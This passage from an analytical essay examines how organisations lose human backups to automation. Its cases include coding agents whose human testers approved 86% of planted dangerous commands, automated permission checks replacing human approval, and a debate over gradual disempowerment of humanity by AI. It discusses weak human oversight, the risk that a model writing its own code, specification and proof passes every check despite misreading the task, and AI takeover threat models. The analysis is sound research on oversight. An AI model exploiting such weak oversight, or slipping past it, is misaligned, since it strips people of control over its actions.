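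Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

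A proof covers only the property that someone specified. For one library, used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a dangerous class of faults within those limits, but the proofs do not cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users need. If Amazon's engineers had written a specification from the outdated wiki, code could have met it and still been wrong.

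With verification, people therefore no longer have to inspect every line for the faults a proof covers, but they still have to judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, a misinterpretation of the task could pass every check. For this reason, Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over specifications, and also over the decision to halt a system.

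### Who controls what gets merged

Reviewers have less time for each line of code because the amount of code has grown. This is the backup most clearly under pressure, but teams have also often lost the human author who understood each change. Both losses can happen without job cuts, and there is no good evidence that layoffs caused Amazon's failures. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied kept a working check by accepting slower reviews, so losing authority to the agent is not inevitable.

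Some of the transfer has been deliberate. Anthropic chose to let an automated check decide most permission requests and published its reasons. The healthcare company Garner Health made the same choice for all 550 of its employees. Elsewhere, individual users had already switched off the requests or approved them out of habit, and their employers had not necessarily decided that they should. When an organisation simply accepts the new default, its software supplier has in effect made the choice.

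A user can still stop the agent, a reviewer can reject a pull request, and an administrator can turn the automated check off. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 requests, so that advice will probably work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read each change properly.

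## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. In the Spanish and US military cases, nobody has shown for certain that real authority passed to the system.

| Case | Backup lost or kept | Reason | Did anyone decide that the machine should decide? | Who could in practice have stopped it? | What exposed the problem? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
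| AccComp's accounts | Accountants' skill faded | The software did the work well | No | Senior managers, by withdrawing the software | The withdrawal itself | Yes, after about two years of relearning |
| Uber's test car | Second employee removed | To run more cars | No | The driver, or managers beforehand | A death | Yes, within nine months |
| Airliner cockpit | Second pilot kept | Legal minimum | Only for routine flying | Either pilot; regulators can refuse smaller crews | Nothing to expose | Not applicable |
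| Michigan's fraud findings | Examiners' judgement of intent removed | Lower costs, stricter enforcement | Yes | The agency's director | Lawyers, judges and agency staff | Yes, after 22 months |
| Spain's risk scores | No separate second opinion to lose | The officer supplies the program's information | Only for the minimum level of protection | An officer, but only upwards; the ministry | Killings of women with low scores | No, though the ministry abolished the lowest rating |
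| US targeting | Most civilian-harm staff cut | New priorities at the top | Officially not for strikes | A commander | The strike on a school | Partly |
| Coding agents | Less review time per line; often no author who understands the code | Far more code | Sometimes | Users, reviewers and administrators | Experiments, surveys and outages | Partly, at some firms |

At Uber and US Central Command, managers cut people who could have caught mistakes. Elsewhere, the more important loss was harder to see in a budget. AccComp's accountants lost skill, software reviewers had less time for each line of code, and Michigan's examiners lost the freedom to use their own judgment.

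In two of the cases, someone measured what the human contributed, and the results were opposite. EASA's researchers found no adequate substitute for the second pilot's checks. Anthropic found that having a tester approve commands would add about half a percentage point to the share that an automated check stopped. A general policy of keeping people in place would therefore have been right for the cockpit but nearly useless for approving commands.

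### Four rival explanations

In Michigan, the order of events suggests that officials deliberately delegated decisions to the fraud software, since the state contracted for it a year before the layoffs. The staff the state lost would probably have repeated many of the errors, because they would have applied the same rules. Preserving examiners' freedom to judge intent would have helped far more than keeping the staff, but officials had removed that freedom on purpose. At Uber, the order of events suggests that the delegation was not deliberate, because managers removed the second employee without ever deciding that the car should have the final say.

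Automation bias can appear even when an organisation keeps its human backups. The best example is an experiment in which testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted. The testers were the human backup and were present throughout, but this made little difference.

People do not always defer like this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who see a computed score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. They found that judges often overrode the scores, and found no sign that judges relied on them too heavily. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed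 a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Judges and hotline staff make one serious decision at a time and have information the program lacks, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a stream of small requests and had no personal stake in the outcome. Automation bias therefore seems to depend heavily on how an organisation arranges the work.

Speed, the most common explanation in military targeting, covers two problems, volume and delay. More staff can handle volume if they start early enough, but if a vehicle will be gone in five minutes, a hundred extra analysts cannot make a ten-minute check fit. The explanation therefore fits the moving targets in Iran best, and keeping the civilian-harm team would have done little for those. It does not fit the school in Minab, which had stood in the same place for years. In software, too, most of the difficulty is volume, so a company could employ more reviewers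 or merge less code.

Justified trust best explains how AccComp's accountants came to rely on their program. Keeping their skills would have taken time for training and practice, and would probably have changed few of their reports while the program was running. The benefit would have come only when managers withdrew the program. In other settings, an active human backup can make results worse. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where letting merchants override the computer's demand forecasts had a negative effect on average.

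Whether courts would make better bail decisions by deferring to an algorithm depends on the tool. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, following an algorithm's advice could have cut the crime rate by up to 24.7% or the jailing rate by up to 41.9%. But a study of a scoring tool that courts use found that it misclassified people more often than judges did.

The loss of the second employee explains the case of Uber's test car better than any of the four rival explanations. Nobody had given the car responsibility for emergencies, its record did not justify trust, and an attentive driver would have had enough time to react. Complacency did play a large part, but a colleague in the next seat would probably have guarded against it.

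### Causing the transfer, hiding it or making it hard to reverse

The loss of human backups can matter even where it did not give the machine its authority. At Uber it probably helped cause the transfer of authority. It may also have done so at Central Command, if the missing staff would have questioned targets that commanders approved. In software, the shortage of review time also makes such a transfer more likely, although the firms that accepted slower reviews kept their checks working.

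Losing a backup can also hide a transfer of decision authority that has another cause. An organisation that replaces staff with AI sees the savings at once but not the loss of skills it still depends on, which *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls "capability masking". AccComp closely fits this description because correct reports concealed how much its accountants had forgotten. In Michigan, examiners who followed the same rules as the program rarely disagreed with it in ways that might have worried a manager.

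The best-documented effect of losing human backups is that automation becomes harder to reverse. Michigan's director could stop the automatic fraud findings with one instruction, but five years later the agency had too few staff for prompt human reviews. An organisation can thus return authority to people in a day but need years to rebuild the capacity to use it.

Old records can also slow the recovery. Frimpong points out that organisations often file a system's outputs as if they were facts. Suppose an agency switches off a program that has wrongly marked a family as high-risk. The next official is skilled and has plenty of time, but sees the mark in the file and treats the family with suspicion because the independent record is gone. This loss differs from AccComp's, and hiring more people would not repair it.

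Frimpong also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a self-learning program helped to flag possible fraud between 2013 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, but official reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Much of the delay was about money and responsibility rather than missing skills, so the case does not show that losing human backups alone makes these systems hard to undo.

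Each role calls for a different response. An organisation can prevent a transfer like Uber's by keeping the post. It can discover a hidden transfer by testing what its people would catch without help. To keep a system reversible, it has to maintain clean records and its people's skills while the system still works well, which is when they are hardest to justify.

### How often this happens

The seven cases cannot show that organisations often lose control in this way, because most of them came to light when something went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into a company where staff regularly overrule the software, or where control has passed to a good program and everyone is better off.

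Studying only public failures can make lost human backups look more common than they are. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use such systems and 100 of them have lost their human backup. A public failure occurs in 5% of those 100 and in 0.5% of the other 900, which gives five failures in the first group and four or five in the second. About half of the failures would then involve a lost backup, although only a tenth of the organisations had lost one. Lost backups can also be undercounted, because a loss of skill may go unnoticed for as long as the system works. Researchers discovered the AccComp case by chance, while asking about something else.

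Surveys avoid the bias towards failures, but they tend to measure formal arrangements. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms. Of their uses of AI, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Among firms using AI, 84% had named someone accountable for their AI framework. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, mainly because they had bought it from outside suppliers.

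These answers suggest that financial firms rarely gave up formal authority. They do not show how often a named person rejected an output, how long that person had to review it, or whether the firm could have kept operating with the system switched off. Firms also rated 62% of their uses as low importance, so losing control of many of them might not have mattered. The survey is also two years old and may be out of date, given how quickly AI changes.

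The rate at which people disagree with the system is a more useful measure, and it varies widely. Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups, and early figures showed that clerks overrode it in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Spanish police change about 5% of risk scores. In the only randomised field trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found, American judges departed from the tool's recommendation about 30% of the time.

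The Polish figure has two reported explanations. Clerks mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors. The first explanation supports the argument from lost slack, although the clerks may never have had enough time. More staff would not fix the second, because a clerk with enough time may still accept the computer's answer if doing so is safer for the clerk's career.

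The judges kept real authority, but with little visible benefit. Error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly between judges who saw the recommendations and judges who did not. The trial covered 1,891 cases and only one scoring tool, so it does not show whether other tools would have the same effect. The 70% agreement rate overstates the tool's influence, since judges would have reached many of the same decisions without it.

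Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from defence to banking for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They chose people for maximum variety and state that the sample is not statistically representative, so the interviews can explain what happens inside organisations but not how common it is. Most usefully for this question, they rate human oversight separately from whether the workforce can sustain its skills. A company can score well on oversight today while training nobody to replace its current reviewers.

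A better survey would measure whether people can still catch errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that AI usage figures do not distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. It suggests testing reviewers with planted errors. A commenter replied that such tests miss organisational failures, such as managers responding slowly to a correct warning or not acting for fear of liability.

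The cases support the commenter's point. The lawyer who objected to Michigan's fraud rules and the analyst who noticed the change at Minab would both have passed a test that only checked whether reviewers notice errors, but neither warning changed anything. A planted error should therefore count as caught only once somebody has blocked or corrected it. If a regulator ran that test on a random sample of organisations, and recorded each one's staff hours and when it last worked without its system, the regulator could begin to judge whether "often" is accurate.

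### What the remedies cost and whether they work

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Restored reviewers | Salaries and delay | Mixed; depends on what reviewers know and may do |
| Legal minimum staffing | A permanent salary, even where the risk is low | Strong that the post survives; weaker on how much safety it adds |
| Manual practice | Working time | Fair for the skills that people practise |
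| Judgement before seeing the output | Extra minutes for each case | Plausible, with little testing in real work |
| Fallback drills | Lost output during the drill | Good at revealing gaps; little evidence on later failures |

Restoring reviewers is the most common response and one of the most expensive. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* found that reviewers often already have the power to override the algorithm, and that most evidence shows this does not improve outcomes. Explaining the algorithm to them did not help either, and may have made it harder for them to spot its mistakes. The hotline study is an important exception, because staff there did respond to wrong scores. Restored reviewers are most likely to help if they have their own information and can disagree without being penalised. Adding more reviewers helps less, especially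 if each relies on the others, as Sagan warned.

A legal minimum staffing level protects a post well from budget cuts, as it has for airline pilots. But no study has measured how many accidents the second pilot prevents, and nobody has published what the rule costs. A staffing requirement can also remain after the job is no longer needed, as it did for flight engineers. A legal minimum makes most sense where a failure would be sudden and irreversible, and where someone has checked that the second person does something the first cannot.

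Manual practice costs less than a permanent post. A company that copied the American rule for reactor operators, which requires at least 56 hours of hands-on work each quarter, would use about a ninth of a full-time employee's hours. AccComp could have managed with less, perhaps by preparing one difficult client's tax report by hand each month. Its later recovery suggests this would have worked. Practice has to cover the skills people have trouble with, though, and the airline pilots in the simulator had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with flying by hand.

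Asking people to record a judgement before they see the computer's answer takes little time. If it added ten minutes to each case, the 20 or so new cases that reach the police in Seville each day would need a little over three extra hours in total. The judgement should come first because people who see an algorithm's answer give more weight to the factors it highlights, often without realising it, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reports. But people may then stick to a poor first guess. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. An organisation should first try this on part of its caseload, and compare both the first and the final judgements with what happened.

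In a fallback drill, an organisation runs without the system for a limited time or simulates its absence. At AccComp, a trial on a few clients would have revealed the unknown function before any client complained. At NERL, a drill would have exposed the lack of training at Prestwick. Drills reduce output somewhat and can cause mistakes, so a hospital or a police force would have to simulate the dangerous parts. They are the most direct way to find out how much fallback capacity is left, but they help only if the organisation then trains or hires someone.

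Drills and planted errors would be a sensible first step for most organisations, because they cost little and indicate which of the more expensive remedies is worth buying.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small steps, and no AI system needs to plan it. They contrast this with the more familiar scenario in which a powerful AI system suddenly seizes control.

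The argument begins with the reasons institutions serve people. Some are explicit, such as votes and consumers' choices, and others are implicit, because institutions need people to function. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers and officials, so neither can ignore them completely. A state funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and may have less reason to please them.

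If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions gradually stop needing people and so have weaker implicit reasons to serve them. The explicit reasons may weaken too, as officials rely on AI to draft laws and voters rely on it to understand them. Losses of human influence in one area spread to others. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over politics, and political decisions shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, a permanent end to humanity's control over its future.

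*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called this one of the smarter arguments of its kind but found it far from convincing. It questioned whether humans had ever been in control. An individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. The post argued that there was no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people either, especially across rival countries, and that lasting checks and balances were much more likely.

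The objection about collusion does not address part of the argument, since Kulveit's mechanism works through separate institutions that each follow their own incentives. At AccComp and Uber, actual authority moved to machines through decisions that each seemed reasonable on their own, although nobody conspired to put a machine in charge and no machine sought the role.

A more detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work, their human owners will receive the income. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states. With honest AI advisers, they would see their loss of control coming and could agree to prevent it. The critique therefore expects either a dangerous concentration of power in a few hands or a failure of alignment, in which AI systems do not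 do what people intend. It rates the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, as about a tenth as likely as those two outcomes.

Others made a similar request for detail in *Gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of the paper. One commenter wanted a simple scenario in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if the safeguards the commenter had listed didn't break down completely, and thought legal rights for AI systems were the most likely starting point. The request is reasonable because a mechanism that works in outline may still fail at a particular step.

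Supporters fairly object to some of the critics' answers. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes a pattern in which each safeguard depends on another. When told that people may lose economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may need its citizens less, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will keep it responsive. Each answer may be right, but the safeguards could all fail together if nobody needs human labour, which would be a common-mode failure on a much larger scale.

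The history of the British monarchy partly supports both sides. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, although the monarch lost control of the money long ago, so a formal right can survive for centuries after the power behind it has gone. But kings lost that power through open conflict as well as gradual drift. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenario omits such resistance. It contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the protest, conflict and changes of attitude that might slow or reverse it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so a serious backlash could come before AI is powerful enough to displace them. He does not claim that the backlash would be peaceful, and thinks the upheaval could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

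There was a good deal of this resistance in the organisational cases. Michigan's legislature changed the law, Uber put a second person back in the car, and pilots' unions are campaigning against smaller crews. Several of the cases support Kulveit's claim that people have influence because institutions need them. In 1981, American pilots obtained a presidential inquiry into crew sizes after threatening to walk out. Google left the Pentagon's Maven project in 2018 after its employees protested, although Palantir then took on the work. Michigan's benefit claimants had no work to withhold from the agency, so they had to rely on lawyers, judges and politicians.

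The cases give weaker support to the critique's suggestion that people can deal with the problems as they emerge. This worked reasonably fast at Uber, where a death made the fault obvious, but at AccComp the loss stayed hidden for years and the firm needed outside experts to repair the damage. The critique also argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. This argument for justified trust may be correct, but someone still has to establish that the AI deserves the trust, and that becomes harder as people lose the ability to judge its work.

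Seven cases cannot show how likely any outcome is for a whole society. In all of them the organisation still needed human workers, so none shows what institutions do when they no longer need them. Most corrections came from outside the organisation. A tax office questioned AccComp's figures, federal investigators examined Uber's crash, and judges rejected most of Michigan's accusations that reached them. Those bodies had kept their own staff and information. If the same systems also advised the tax office, the investigators and the courts, all of them could miss an organisation's mistakes, and there is no comparable body outside a whole society to notice.
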